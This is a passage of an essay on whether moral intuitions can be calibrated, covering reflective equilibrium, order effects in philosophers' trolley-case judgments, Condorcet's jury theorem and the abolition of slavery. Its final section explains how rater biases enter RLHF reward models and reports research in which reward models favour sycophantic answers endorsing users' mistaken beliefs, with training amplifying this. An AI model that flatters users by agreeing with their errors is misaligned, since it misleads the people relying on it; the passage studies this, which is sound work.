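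The chance that both are right is 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. The chance that both are wrong is 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. They agree in either case, so

chance of being right, given that they agree = 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 84%

If one intuition merely copies the other, the probability that their shared judgment is correct is still 70 percent, because the copy adds nothing. If each intuition is no better than a coin toss, the probability is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.25), or 50 percent. It would stay at 50 percent even if ten such intuitions agreed, because none of them provides any evidence for agreement to strengthen.

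Richard Brandt argued in 1979 that defenders of reflective equilibrium had given no reason to think that people's initial moral beliefs are credible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he accepted that people start out more confident in some moral beliefs than in others, but saw no reason why this confidence should match how credible the beliefs are, so even beliefs that fit together perfectly might be false.

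Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath imagine a calm, well-informed person with nothing to gain who is confident that morality requires killing people at random. By the usual definition, this belief is a considered judgment, so the person may start from it, find principles that fit it, and end in reflective equilibrium.

Carl Knight compares someone who believes in random killing to a scientist so committed to creationism that their findings are unreasonable, even though they apparently follow scientific procedure. We don't blame the procedure for those findings. But the creationist has to explain away fossils, which exist whatever the creationist believes, while the believer in random killing has to explain away only other people's moral judgments.

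Scanlon has a better reply. He denies that everyone who conscientiously reaches reflective equilibrium is justified in accepting the result. When someone reaches a different equilibrium from ours, we should find out where we diverged and ask who made the better decision there. In this case we would soon find their judgment about random killing and reject it. That seems right, but we would be relying on our own conviction that random killing is wrong, which we trusted before we began. So the method needs some judgments with initial credibility. Few people would deny that the judgment against random killing has it, so Brandt's objection is more serious for judgments like the verdict on Push.

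### How independent are a person's intuitions?

The 84 percent figure also assumes independence. A philosopher who has defended a principle for twenty years may come to have the intuitions it implies, and those intuitions then partly reflect the theory they are meant to test. Alice Baderin suggests using the public's verdicts on particular cases instead, because most people don't have a moral theory that could shape their verdicts. This would reduce the influence of theory, but members of the public still share an evolutionary history and often a culture.

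Reflective equilibrium also creates agreement that isn't independent. If Anna changes her verdict on Push because it conflicts with her principle, she is doing something like adjusting one scale to match another, so the new verdict doesn't independently confirm the principle. Any evidence her intuitions provide comes from how well they fitted together before she adjusted them, and from her reasons for changing the verdict rather than the principle.

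Even a small doubt about independence matters when many intuitions agree. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a group of intuitions all come from one source, which is right 70 percent of the time, and a 90 percent chance that they are independent. If *n* of them agree,

chance of being right = (0.07 + 0.9 × 0.7ⁿ) / (0.1 + 0.9 × (0.7ⁿ + 0.3ⁿ))

| Intuitions that all agree | If certainly independent | With a 10% chance of a common source |
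|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 84% | 82% |
| 4 | 97% | 88% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 76% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 70% |

In the last column, ten intuitions that agree are weaker evidence than four that agree. If ten independent intuitions were each right 70 percent of the time, about three would usually disagree with the rest, and all ten would agree less than 3 percent of the time. When all ten do agree, they probably have a common source and amount to a single intuition.

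Unanimity isn't always a reason to distrust a moral judgment. If people are right 99 percent of the time about whether it is wrong to torture a child for fun, ten of them will usually agree even if they judge independently. But to know whether unanimity is suspicious, we have to know roughly how reliable the individual judgments are, and we were hoping to learn that from their agreement.

### Fitting a curve to the readings

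Cummins's comparison with science suggests another way to see which errors reflective equilibrium can remove. Fitting a principle to moral judgments is like drawing a line through scattered measurements. Suppose someone weighs one, two, three and four identical bricks on a faulty scale and gets 6, 6, 8 and 12 kilograms. Each brick really weighs 2 kilograms. The scale reads three kilograms too high, and each reading also has a random error of one kilogram up or down. The straight line that fits best, in the sense that it minimises the squares of the gaps, is

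reading = 2 × number of bricks + 3

In this example the random errors cancel exactly, and the line has the correct slope but still includes the full three-kilogram bias. With real data the random errors would only roughly cancel.

A wiggly curve through all four points would fit the readings perfectly, including their random errors. A moral theory with a separate exception for every awkward judgment would likewise fit any errors in those judgments. This gives philosophers a good reason to prefer simple principles, at least when their judgments contain a lot of random error.

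The owner of this scale could discover the bias by noticing that, according to the line, zero bricks weigh three kilograms. Background theories are supposed to expose errors in roughly this way in wide reflective equilibrium. But suppose instead that the scale makes everything seem 50 percent heavier. The readings then cluster around three kilograms per brick, and the line looks fine because it gives zero bricks a weight of zero. Similarly, if everyone gives a cousin's interests twice the weight they deserve, the principle that cousins count double will fit people's judgments very well. To detect the error, someone would need a theory that conflicts with that principle and a reason to trust the theory more than the judgments.

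Fitting can even remove correct judgments. Cummins notes that what counts as a plausible reason for dismissing an observation depends partly on the theory one already has. If four scales read 73 kilograms and one reads 70, we will probably discard the reading of 70, even if it is correct. In a slave-owning society, someone who occasionally felt that a slave's suffering mattered as much as anyone's might have dismissed the feeling as sentimental because it conflicted with nearly everything else they believed about slaves.

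We can also try reflective equilibrium on a subject where we know the answers. Stich (1988), in *Reflective Equilibrium, Analytic Epistemology and the Problem of Cognitive Diversity*, uses the gambler's fallacy. The chance of throwing a seven with two fair dice is always 1/6, but many people think a seven in the dice game craps becomes more likely each time someone throws something else. Stich argues that the fallacy probably passes Goodman's test for some people, since they reason this way and accept the principle when somebody spells it out. Some nineteenth-century logic textbooks endorsed it.

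Stich admits that it is an empirical question how many people would keep the principle after careful reflection. A defender can reply that wide equilibrium would include probability theory, which would expose the mistake. Stich isn't impressed, because showing that anyone is in wide equilibrium about anything is so hard that nobody could easily produce a counterexample. Still, the reply is plausible for dice, because a gambler can record a thousand throws and see whether sevens are more common after a long gap. Nobody can make a similar record of when pushing someone off a bridge is wrong.

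### Discounting suspect intuitions

We might be able to identify some bad intuitions even if we can't certify the good ones. The intuitionist philosopher Michael Huemer proposes discounting intuitions that probably come from sources such as evolved preferences, culture or strong emotion. He puts more trust in formal intuitions, such as the intuition that if one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third.

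In the earlier calculation, discounting an intuition means lowering its chance of being right. Suppose we learn that one of the two intuitions about the push is mostly a reaction to physical contact, and we lower its chance from 70 to 55 percent. The chance that both are right is now 0.7 × 0.55, or 0.385, and the chance that both are wrong is 0.3 × 0.45, or 0.135. Their agreement then makes the verdict 74 percent likely to be correct, instead of 84. If we would have had the intuition whether or not the push was wrong, we should lower its chance to 50 percent, and it no longer affects how likely the verdict is to be correct.

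It is hard to know how large a correction to apply to a moral intuition. We could work this out from a theory of how moral intuitions are produced, but at present we have at most some reasons for suspicion, and they apply to a very wide range of intuitions. For example, evolution explains our dislike of pain at least as well as it explains our preference for relatives, so if an evolutionary explanation is a reason to doubt one, it is also a reason to doubt the other. Formal intuitions may well escape these suspicions, but they rule out very little. Someone who gives their cousins' interests double weight can rank every outcome without violating Huemer's principle about better and worse.

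Folke Tersman thinks reflective equilibrium can do this kind of discounting itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he was responding to Singer's argument that evolved emotions distort our verdicts on cases like Push. If the argument is convincing, people can redefine "considered judgment" to exclude such verdicts. Or they can let the verdicts in and revise them afterwards, using Singer's argument as a background theory.

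This works best when people agree that an influence is irrelevant, as they generally do about order. Wiegmann and colleagues found that people who judged Switch at the end of the series that starts with Push rated it about 1.8 points lower, on average, than people who judged it alone. Someone who judged it at the end of that series could therefore raise their answer by 1.8 points. But this would make the answer more accurate only if people judge Switch better when they have seen no other case, and psychology can't establish whether they do.

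### The charge of emptiness

Critics object to this flexibility. If someone shows that moral intuitions are biased, a defender of wide reflective equilibrium can agree, add the finding to the background theories, and keep the method. Singer calls the method "close to vacuous". Joseph Raz says that it returns us to the usual arguments about which methods and theories are best, and so is "not a method in moral philosophy at all".

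Scanlon concedes that the charge is "largely correct", but he thinks the method does rule out deciding in advance that some class of judgments or principles is justified on other grounds, or that some class of considered judgments should be left out.

So the method has some content, but what it excludes makes it harder to use for calibration. Extrapolative calibration starts from a certified class of judgments, and Scanlon says we can't have one at the outset. His second rule also conflicts with Huemer's discounting, if the discounting is done before reflection begins, and with Tersman's suggestion that we redefine considered judgments to keep suspect ones out. We could still arrive at all of these during reflection. For example, someone might conclude, after weighing everything, that everyday judgments about cruelty are trustworthy and that intuitions about physical contact aren't.

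But then we are calibrating our intuitions with the arguments about cruelty and contact, and reflective equilibrium is only the instruction to take those arguments into account. Regnault would also have been right to consider all the evidence and make his beliefs fit together, but he still needed two air thermometers to compare.

### Doing without an external standard

Constructivists can reject Cummins's demand, at least if they think moral truth depends on each person's own values. In 1974 Rawls described the study of reflective equilibrium as "a kind of psychology" that doesn't assume any objective moral truths. For these constructivists, the standard may be what a person would accept after full reflection, so Anna can be right to accept the push and Ben right to reject it. The believer in random killing may also be right, if consistent enough. Many people will think this is a good reason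 to reject this kind of constructivism. Kantian constructivists avoid this problem by arguing that no rational agent could believe in random killing.

Constructivists still have a measurement problem, because a person can have more than one equilibrium. David Copp objected in 1985 that the standard drifts, since people can change their judgments while the relevant facts stay the same. Anna ended up with Numbers, which permits the push, instead of Means, which forbids it, only because she happened to consider Drop before Push, and that order doesn't seem to be one of her values.

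A constructivist could say that both equilibria express her values equally well. A more cautious constructivist could count only the verdicts she would reach by every reasonable route. She can test for these without an external standard by starting again from her original judgments, taking the cases in a different order, and seeing which verdicts stay the same. Numbers and Means both permit diverting the trolley, so her values settle Switch. They don't settle Push or Drop, and her confidence about those two comes from the order in which she considered them.

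## Whether expert judgment and agreement provide a standard

Anna and Ben could ask a moral philosopher which of them is right about Push, or ask eleven and go with the majority. This would help if philosophers judge such cases better than other people do, or if agreement among them is evidence of the truth, but those are separate claims. Philosophers might judge better than other people but all have learned from the same few papers, so asking eleven would add little to asking one. Or they might judge no better than anyone else but make their mistakes independently. A large majority would then be good evidence, provided that each philosopher was right more often than not.

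Most experiments on moral intuition have used students or members of the public. Defenders of intuition argue that the results are therefore weak evidence about philosophers' intuitions, just as ordinary people's poor intuitions about infinity are no reason to distrust mathematicians. Philosophers call this argument the expertise defence.

### Philosophers in the laboratory

*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman 2012) compared professional philosophers with other academics and with people who had no advanced degree. The order in which people read the cases affected the judgments of all three groups by similar amounts. Among philosophers, 73 percent rated Push and Switch the same when they read Push first, compared with 54 percent when they read Switch first.

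Later in the questionnaire, participants answered a general question about whether using one person's death as a means to saving several is morally better than, worse than or the same as causing the death as a side effect. Everyone had judged the same cases by then, but 62 percent of the philosophers who had read Switch first said "worse", as the doctrine of double effect implies, compared with 46 percent of those who had read Push first. The gap was larger when the order of a second pair of cases, about moral luck, had the same kind of influence. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) reports that 70 percent of philosophers said "worse" when both orders encouraged them to distinguish similar cases, and 28 percent when both encouraged them to treat similar cases alike. Among philosophers with a PhD and a background in ethics, the figures were 62 and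 29 percent.

If philosophers come to accept principles this way, that is a problem for reflective equilibrium. When a philosopher adjusts a principle to fit verdicts that depend on order, the verdicts gain theoretical support, which makes the effect of the order harder to notice.

For their 2015 study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated Switch and either Push or Drop from 1 ("extremely morally good") to 7 ("extremely morally bad"). The researchers told half of them to think of arguments on both sides and of other ways to describe each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering.

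Across both groups, the average rating of Switch was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, a shift from slightly good to slightly bad. The average for Push changed only from 5.5 to 5.2. The order of the cases affected philosophers about as much as everyone else. People who had to reflect took roughly twice as long to answer and drew more distinctions between the cases, but the order affected them as much as it did the others.

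Philosophers did no better if they were familiar with trolley problems and double effect (about three quarters of them), said they already had a stable opinion (40 percent), or considered themselves experts on the subject (20 percent). Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26 percent rated the two cases the same when Switch came first and 56 percent when it came second, compared with 42 and 52 percent of the other philosophers. There were only 99 specialists in this comparison, so they may not really be worse, but there is no sign that they are better.

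The same people also answered versions of the disease problem, some of which were about a nuclear accident. The table shows how many chose the gamble in the first problem they saw, and the smallest error rate this implies (half the gap between the two wordings).

| | Outcomes described as deaths | Outcomes described as people saved | Minimum error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 79% | 32% | 23.5% |
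| Other academics | 83% | 43% | 20% |

As before, the minimum falls to zero if people may choose either programme. Mandel's objection, that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", is harder to apply here. Schwitzgebel and Cushman point out that it predicts the same pattern in the second, similarly worded problem people saw, but answers to that problem moved towards an even split. Experts on framing should also have known that the numbers were meant to be exact, and they showed no smaller effect.

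The new study did not replicate an important finding from 2012, that the order of cases affects which principles philosophers accept. This time, 59 percent of philosophers accepted double effect when Switch came first and 62 percent when it came second, a difference that could easily be chance. This doesn't show that the original finding was wrong, because the new questionnaire differed from the old one in several ways, and only 66 of the philosophers were both in the condition closest to the original and unaware of earlier research of this kind. Still, the evidence that order changes philosophers' verdicts is now much stronger than the evidence that it changes their principles.

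### A smaller advantage, and a bias that vanished

The supposed tendency of philosophers to judge their own actions differently from other people's has held up less well. In *Moral intuitions*, Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) gave 62 philosophers the case in which Jim can save a group of captives by shooting one of them. Only 9 percent of those who read about Jim thought he was morally obliged to shoot, compared with 36 percent of those who read about themselves in his place. Students had shown the opposite pattern. In a version of Switch given to 49 other philosophers, 89 percent of those asked about themselves said it was permissible to divert the trolley, compared with 64 percent of those asked about a man called John.

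The samples were small, and the reversal between philosophers and students was odd. FORRT's *The Actor–Observer Bias and Moral Intuitions* records a failed attempt in 2018 to replicate the earlier study of lay people on which the work with Switch was based. Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, then report a larger experiment that tested five framing effects at once and found no such bias in either philosophers or the public. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to select favorable results afterwards.

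In one of their cases, a shark is swimming towards five people. Carl, on a pier, can divert it by making loud noises, but it will then kill a fisherman. Some people read that the noises would result in "the five swimmers being saved", and others that they would result in "the fisherman being killed". The difference in wording significantly changed the answers of lay people but not those of moral philosophers. In a version of the disease problem, framing affected both groups. It also affected both groups across all five cases combined. The effect was somewhat smaller among the philosophers, but the difference was not statistically significant.

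So philosophers may have an advantage in some cases. The evidence from the shark case is weak, however, because a significant effect in one group and none in another doesn't show that the groups differ. Horvath and Wiegmann later accepted that the difference they had reported there wouldn't survive a correction for multiple tests, though they expect it to replicate. They also think nobody could have predicted without experiments which cases philosophers would handle better. A philosopher who wants to claim immunity to a bias would first have to test for that immunity.

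Ethicists also seem to do worse than lay people in one case. Kauppinen, in *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, describes an experiment by Wiegmann, Horvath and Karina Meyer in which the agent can save nine people by pushing one. When ethicists judged this case first, 32 percent found the push acceptable. Others first judged a version with six options, such as dropping two people through a trapdoor or redirecting another train at the cost of four lives, and 55 percent of them then accepted the push in the simple case. This is a large shift, because the verdict on pushing hardly moves in most experiments. According to Horvath (2022), in *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy*, a shift between the two versions was highly significant among ethicists but not significant among lay people.

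### Did the experiments test expertise?

Rini, in *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, finds the 2012 results puzzling. Philosophers have taught trolley problems for years, and some have published on them. Asked about Switch, they could report the view they already hold, which the order of the cases in a questionnaire couldn't affect. If their answers did shift, Rini thinks, perhaps they weren't really experts, weren't paying attention or had never made up their minds. None of these explanations would count against the considered judgments of people who had made up their minds.

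A fourth possibility is that philosophers' views are unstable. Rini argues that this would be harmless if they knew it, since they wouldn't base a theory on those views. She cites a study by Jennifer Cole Wright in which ordinary people felt less confident about the judgments that were more likely to change with the order of presentation. If philosophers can also sense which of their intuitions are unstable, they might use intuitions better than other people do, even if they don't have better ones.

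Schwitzgebel and Cushman answered much of this in their 2015 study. They asked about familiarity and stability, made people slow down, and found the same effects among philosophers who said their opinions were stable. Rini could reply that few professionals like to describe their own opinions as unstable. She proposes a better test, in which researchers would question the same philosophers on two occasions, record their confidence and let them answer "not sure".

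Rini also takes some comfort from the gap between 70 and 28 percent, which she reads as showing that order affected the principles of only 42 percent of philosophers. But as in the disease problem, the gap gives only the minimum share who would have answered differently with the order changed.

Kauppinen objects that the experiments take cases out of the setting in which philosophers are good at using them. Thomson introduced Switch to test the idea that it is always worse to do harm than to allow it. A reader of her paper knows what is at stake, has similar cases in mind and can look for a flaw in the argument. Someone filling in a questionnaire has none of these advantages and may mainly want to finish. Kauppinen also complains that Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked how bad the acts were. The philosophical dispute is about whether the acts are permissible, and two acts can both be wrong without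 being equally bad.

This is a fair limit on what the experiments establish. But putting a case back into its theoretical setting also lets the theory influence the verdict, as Kauppinen acknowledges, crediting the point to Rini. A philosopher whose argument requires Switch to be permissible may be biased toward judging it permissible.

Kauppinen's other defence is that philosophers revise their first verdicts in response to criticism and defer to colleagues known to be careful with cases. Max Deutsch and Herman Cappelen go further and deny that philosophers rely on intuitions about cases at all. On their reading of famous papers, philosophers argue for their verdicts. Horvath, who is sceptical of expert intuition, finds this view convincing and thinks philosophers should always give arguments for their verdicts. But those arguments need premises, such as the claim that it is wrong to treat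 a person merely as a means. If people accept the premise because it seems right, they are still relying on an intuition, and the same doubts apply to it.

### What a chess player has and an ethicist lacks

Horvath compares philosophers with chess players. A typical international master loses to an average club player less than once in a hundred games. Even masters show some order effects when they solve chess problems, but in one study grandmasters didn't. Horvath suspects that people become immune to such biases only as a by-product of extreme skill.

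He finds nothing like this gap in philosophy. Across several studies, philosophers and lay people mostly gave similar verdicts. This is evidence against the idea that philosophers see something the public entirely misses, but it can't show that philosophers are poor judges. A good judge and an average one will give the same answer on an easy case, just as a doctor and a passer-by will both say a leg is broken when the bone is sticking out. In chess, we can tell who is better from the results of games, without relying on the players' opinions of each other.

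Chess players acquire their skill by studying thousands of positions and quickly finding out which of their moves were bad. Ethicists get no comparable feedback. As Kauppinen says, nothing changes colour when someone wrongly classifies an act as permissible. He doubts that anyone can test for skill with moral cases except by using their own judgment to assess other people's judgments. He considers Frances Kamm an expert because he has read her books. That may be a good reason, but someone with different intuitions could read the same books and conclude that she is consistently wrong.

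Moral philosophers do get other kinds of feedback. They may learn that a policy they argued would reduce suffering didn't, and a referee will probably notice if they contradict themselves. These corrections should make them better at facts and logic, and there is some evidence that philosophers reason unusually well. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a study in which philosophers did better than others on sums designed to tempt people into a wrong answer. However, Anna and Ben agree about all the facts of Push, and neither has disputed the other's logic.

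The feedback ethics students get on their verdicts is mostly what their teachers and colleagues think. A student who finds it obviously fine to push the man off the footbridge will meet with surprise or disapproval, and may either change the verdict or leave ethics for another subject. This can make philosophers agree more whether or not it makes them more accurate.

### How far philosophers agree

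The largest source of data on philosophers' opinions is the PhilPapers survey, which David Bourget and David Chalmers ran in 2009 and 2020. The table gives rounded 2020 figures for respondents who accepted or leaned towards each answer. The rest were undecided, rejected the question or gave some other reply.

| Question | More popular answer | Less popular answer |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | Divert the trolley: 63% | Don't: 13% |
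| Push | Don't push: 56% | Push: 22% |
| Capital punishment | Impermissible: 75% | Permissible: 18% |
| Is moral realism true? | Yes: 62% | No: 26% |

This is more agreement than philosophy's reputation suggests, but many of these opinions are tentative. In the earlier survey, Rini reports, only 48 percent firmly chose either to divert the trolley or not to. Philosophers also agree much less about why acts are right or wrong. Just 25 percent there firmly endorsed any one of the three main families of moral theory, which base morality on consequences, duties or virtues. In 2020, roughly a third of respondents favored each of the three.

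Among the philosophers who took a side, about 83 percent would divert the trolley and about 72 percent wouldn't push. If there is a single right answer about Push, either about 72 percent of them have it or about 28 percent do, and we can't determine which from the survey.

### Condorcet's eleven judges

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved a theorem that seems to make majorities much more impressive than their members. Suppose eleven judges vote on a yes-or-no question. Each is right with probability *p*, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if at least six of them are, so

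chance that the majority is right = Σ C(11, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)¹¹⁻ᵏ, for *k* from 6 to 11

where C(11, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* judges out of eleven. If *p* is 0.6, the six terms are about 0.221, 0.236, 0.177, 0.089, 0.027 and 0.004, which add up to 0.75. Eleven mediocre judges are right three times out of four, and a hundred and one of them would be right 98 percent of the time.

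If each judge is right only 40 percent of the time, the same formula gives a 25 percent chance that the majority is right with eleven judges, and a 2 percent chance with a hundred and one. Voting amplifies whatever tendency the judges have, so a bias that makes each of them slightly less accurate than a coin toss makes the majority of a large group almost certainly wrong. Condorcet knew this, and worried about questions on which most voters are prejudiced.

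Now suppose that the judges went to the same graduate school. On each question, every judge has a 50 percent chance of repeating what the school taught and otherwise thinks independently. The school is right on 60 percent of questions, and so is each judge when thinking independently. Individually, the judges are therefore as accurate as before.

When the school is right, each judge is right with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.8, and a majority of eleven is right 99 percent of the time. When the school is wrong, each judge is right with probability 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3, and the majority is right only 8 percent of the time. Overall,

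chance that the majority is right = 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.08 ≈ 62%

| Number of judges | Independent, each right 60% of the time | Same training, each right 60% of the time | Independent, each right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 62% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 60% | 2% |

When judges share the same training, eleven are barely better than one, and a hundred and one are no better than one, because a large panel's verdict only reflects what its members were taught.

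The 50 percent figure is invented, and nobody knows the real one for moral philosophers. It presumably varies by topic. Most of them first read about Switch and Push in the same textbooks, often in the same order and alongside the standard verdicts. They are less likely to have formed their views on capital punishment in a seminar, although they may have picked them up from friends.

Like philosophers, most lay people accept Switch and reject Push, so graduate school can't be the only source of those verdicts. In *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable*, Knobe says he had expected intuitions to vary considerably between demographic groups and was "completely caught off guard" when they didn't. This stability makes it less likely that one profession or culture produced these intuitions. But people everywhere share an evolutionary history, which could take the place of graduate school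 in the calculation. And if the public already shares the philosophers' verdicts, the philosophers' agreement adds little evidence for them.

### Parfit's mountain

Agreement would be more convincing if people reached it from different starting points. In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit argued that the defenders of three rival moral theories were "climbing the same mountain on different sides", because the best versions of their theories lead to the same principles. On the Kantian theory, we should follow principles that everyone could rationally will. On the second, we should follow the rules that would have the best consequences, and on Scanlon's, principles that nobody could reasonably reject.

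Critics dispute whether the theories converge. Even if they do, they aren't independent the way a gas thermometer and a cooling clock are. Philosophers have spent decades revising all three to avoid conclusions that nearly everyone finds repugnant. Utilitarians, for instance, turned to rules partly because judging each act by its consequences seemed to permit punishing innocent people. We should expect theories adjusted to fit the same intuitions to converge, so their convergence gives those intuitions little extra support.

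Parfit also hoped for agreement between people. He thought that everyone would have similar moral beliefs if they knew the relevant facts, understood the arguments and were free from distorting influences. This mattered to him because if such people still disagreed deeply, it would be hard to believe that any of us can recognise moral truths.

His prediction is difficult to test because nobody has ever been in these ideal conditions, and a defender may be tempted to blame any remaining disagreement on a distorting influence. To keep the prediction from being empty, the defender would have to identify the distorting influences, such as self-interest or ignorance, before seeing which side they favour.

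Sarah McGrath argued in *Moral Realism without Convergence* (2010) that realists needn't share Parfit's hope that people in ideal conditions would agree. If moral truth doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, it doesn't depend on what people would think in ideal conditions either. On this view, the calm, consistent believer in random killing would be wrong even if he knew every fact, followed every argument and never changed his mind.

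McGrath seems right that permanent disagreement wouldn't refute realism. But Parfit's worry remains, because it is about knowledge. If Anna and Ben would still disagree about Push after an ideal discussion, there may be a fact about who is right, but at least one of them has a faulty instrument and neither can find out which one. The same outcome is less troubling for a constructivist, who can conclude that their values differ.

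### The rejection of slavery

People who believe in moral progress often point to slavery. For most of recorded history it was legal in much of the world, and many educated people defended it. Aristotle argued that some human beings are slaves by nature. Today hardly anyone defends it openly, and no government does.

If wide agreement were enough, the free citizens of ancient Athens would have had excellent evidence that slavery was permissible. Their agreement was weak evidence because they had a stake in the answer, had learned it from one another, and didn't count the opinions of the enslaved.

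The later agreement that slavery is wrong is more credible, partly because it came from people who had little else in common. Quakers in Pennsylvania opposed slavery on religious grounds, and in 1776 they barred their members from owning slaves. French revolutionaries appealed to natural rights, and Jeremy Bentham appealed to suffering. In 1789 Olaudah Equiano gave British readers a first-hand account of being enslaved. The change also went against a bias that we can identify without first deciding whether slavery is wrong, since people who profited from slavery had a motive to approve of it.

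A sceptic can offer other explanations for the change in opinion about slavery. The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that Britain turned against slavery largely because its Caribbean colonies were in economic decline. If so, self-interest produced both the old opinion and the new one. Seymour Drescher replied in the 1970s that the slave trade was still valuable when Parliament abolished it in 1807, so Britain acted at some cost to itself. Elsewhere, coercion was part of the cause. Brazil suppressed its slave trade in 1850 after British warships had seized slave ships in its waters, and a country that changes its laws under threat doesn't provide independent evidence that the old laws were wrong.

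Events did test one of the arguments for slavery, that freed people would be unable to look after themselves. After emancipation in the 1830s, many freed Jamaicans left the plantations, bought or occupied small plots and farmed them. Planters who had relied on the argument could see that it was false. But the farms gave planters no reason to change their minds if they simply thought that a black family's freedom mattered less than their sugar harvest, because that judgment didn't depend on a prediction.

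## How errors in human moral judgment enter AI training

A company that wants its chatbot to give sensible moral advice usually pays people to supply moral judgments. Suppose a user asks whether to break a promise to a friend to help a stranger. The chatbot writes two answers, one in favour of keeping the promise and one in favour of breaking it, and a paid rater picks the one they think is better. The company uses many thousands of such choices to build a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. It then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score well. Developers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

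Reward models usually rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If *g* is A's score minus B's, then

chance that a rater prefers A = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᵍ)

Equal scores give an even chance. To get the scores from the raters' choices, one turns the formula round. If a share *p* of raters prefer A, the gap is

*g* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

So if 80 percent prefer A, its score should be ln 4, or about 1.39, higher than B's.

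By this standard, a reward model is good if it predicts which answer raters will pick. The company has calibrated one instrument against another, like someone who marks the dial of a homemade scale by comparing it with a bathroom scale. If the bathroom scale reads three kilograms too high, the homemade one will too, and their agreement won't reveal the error. Thermoscopes could expose the errors of touch because heat acted on them directly, but a reward model is shaped only by text and people's choices.

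### Random flips and shifted majorities

Suppose 80 percent of raters prefer A, but 14 percent of the labels flip at random because people misread an answer or click the wrong button. Then

share of labels favouring A = 0.80 × 0.86 + 0.20 × 0.14 = 71.6%

The learned preference is weaker, but it still favours A. Random flips shrink every majority towards 50 percent, but they can't reverse it unless more than half the labels flip.

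More labels would make the 71.6 percent figure more precise but wouldn't bring it back up to 80 percent. A company that knows the 14 percent flip rate, perhaps from asking the same raters twice, can recover the 80 percent, since (0.716 − 0.14) / (1 − 2 × 0.14) = 0.80.

Suppose only 55 percent of raters prefer A, and the wording of the question lowers this to 45 percent. The reward model learns the opposite preference, and asking the same raters again in the same words doesn't reveal the mistake.

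| Labels | Share favouring A | A's score minus B's |
|---|---|---|
| Large majority, no errors | 80% | 1.39 |
| Large majority, 14% random flips | 71.6% | 0.92 |
| Large majority, wording costs A ten points | 70% | 0.85 |
| Small majority, no errors | 55% | 0.20 |
| Small majority, 14% random flips | 53.6% | 0.14 |
| Small majority, wording costs A ten points | 45% | −0.20 |

For the large majority, the two kinds of error do about equal harm. For the small majority, random flips roughly double the number of labels the company needs to find out which answer has the majority, while the wording effect leads it to the wrong answer no matter how many labels it collects.

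Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful or distressing work could also change which answers raters prefer. If it shifts most raters in the same direction, for example towards more soothing answers, averaging won't remove the effect, and companies that check raters by how well they agree with one another won't catch it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis and have no data showing that it happens. They point out that most of the public evidence about strain comes from people who moderate harmful content, not from people who compare chatbot answers.

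### Why training magnifies consistent errors

After fitting the reward model, the company trains the chatbot to score well, usually with a penalty for straying too far from the way it answered before. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of this step. If β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores, their result implies that

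odds of A against B after training = odds before training × *e*^(β*g*)

Suppose that A is the right answer and that the chatbot gave A and B equally often before training. The wording effect turned a 55 percent majority for A into a 55 percent majority for B. With β = 1, the trained chatbot gives answer B 55 percent of the time, as often as the raters do. With β = 10, it gives B 88 percent of the time, and with β = 20, 98 percent.

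Training magnifies correct preferences by the same formula, so random flips matter less. If the only errors are 14 percent random flips, a chatbot trained with β = 10 answers correctly 81 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent after the wording effect.

Random errors can also become consistent ones at this stage. If only a few raters compared answers of some unusual kind, their mistakes may not have cancelled out, and the reward model will repeat the resulting scoring error on every answer of that kind. Training then pushes the chatbot towards whichever answers the reward model overrates.

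Shapira and colleagues tested their theory on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users who are wrong. They added a user's mistaken opinion to factual questions, then generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it for each prompt. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, publicly available reward models gave higher average scores to the answers that endorsed the mistake.

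The researchers then had a chatbot write several answers to each prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest. On prompts where the reward model already favoured endorsing the mistake, choosing from more answers made the selected answer more likely to endorse it. On the other prompts, choosing from more answers made the selected answer more truthful.

At least part of this bias seems to come from the raters. Shapira and colleagues cite an analysis of human preference data by Sharma and others, which found that raters tend to favour answers that match the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness. Shapira's group also suspects that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the question rates the answers, because that person may share the misconception behind the question, but they haven't tested this.

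One proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the score of any answer that endorses a user's false belief. This requires knowing which beliefs are false, which is possible for questions of fact. But if a user says it is fine to push someone in front of a trolley to save five people, the company training the model would first have to decide whether the user is wrong.

### Instability in the surveys

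Researchers also collect moral judgments for more specialised systems, such as software that might help hospitals allocate kidneys. They usually ask each person once, which can't show whether that person would give the same answer again. Boerstler and colleagues repeated questions in their kidney survey. Among the 52 people who answered enough questions to analyse, those choosing between ten years of life for patient A and twenty for patient B departed from their own usual choice about 14 percent of the time. The figures were similar for two other controversial pairs, but 1 percent or less for three easy pairs, where nearly everyone chose the same patient.

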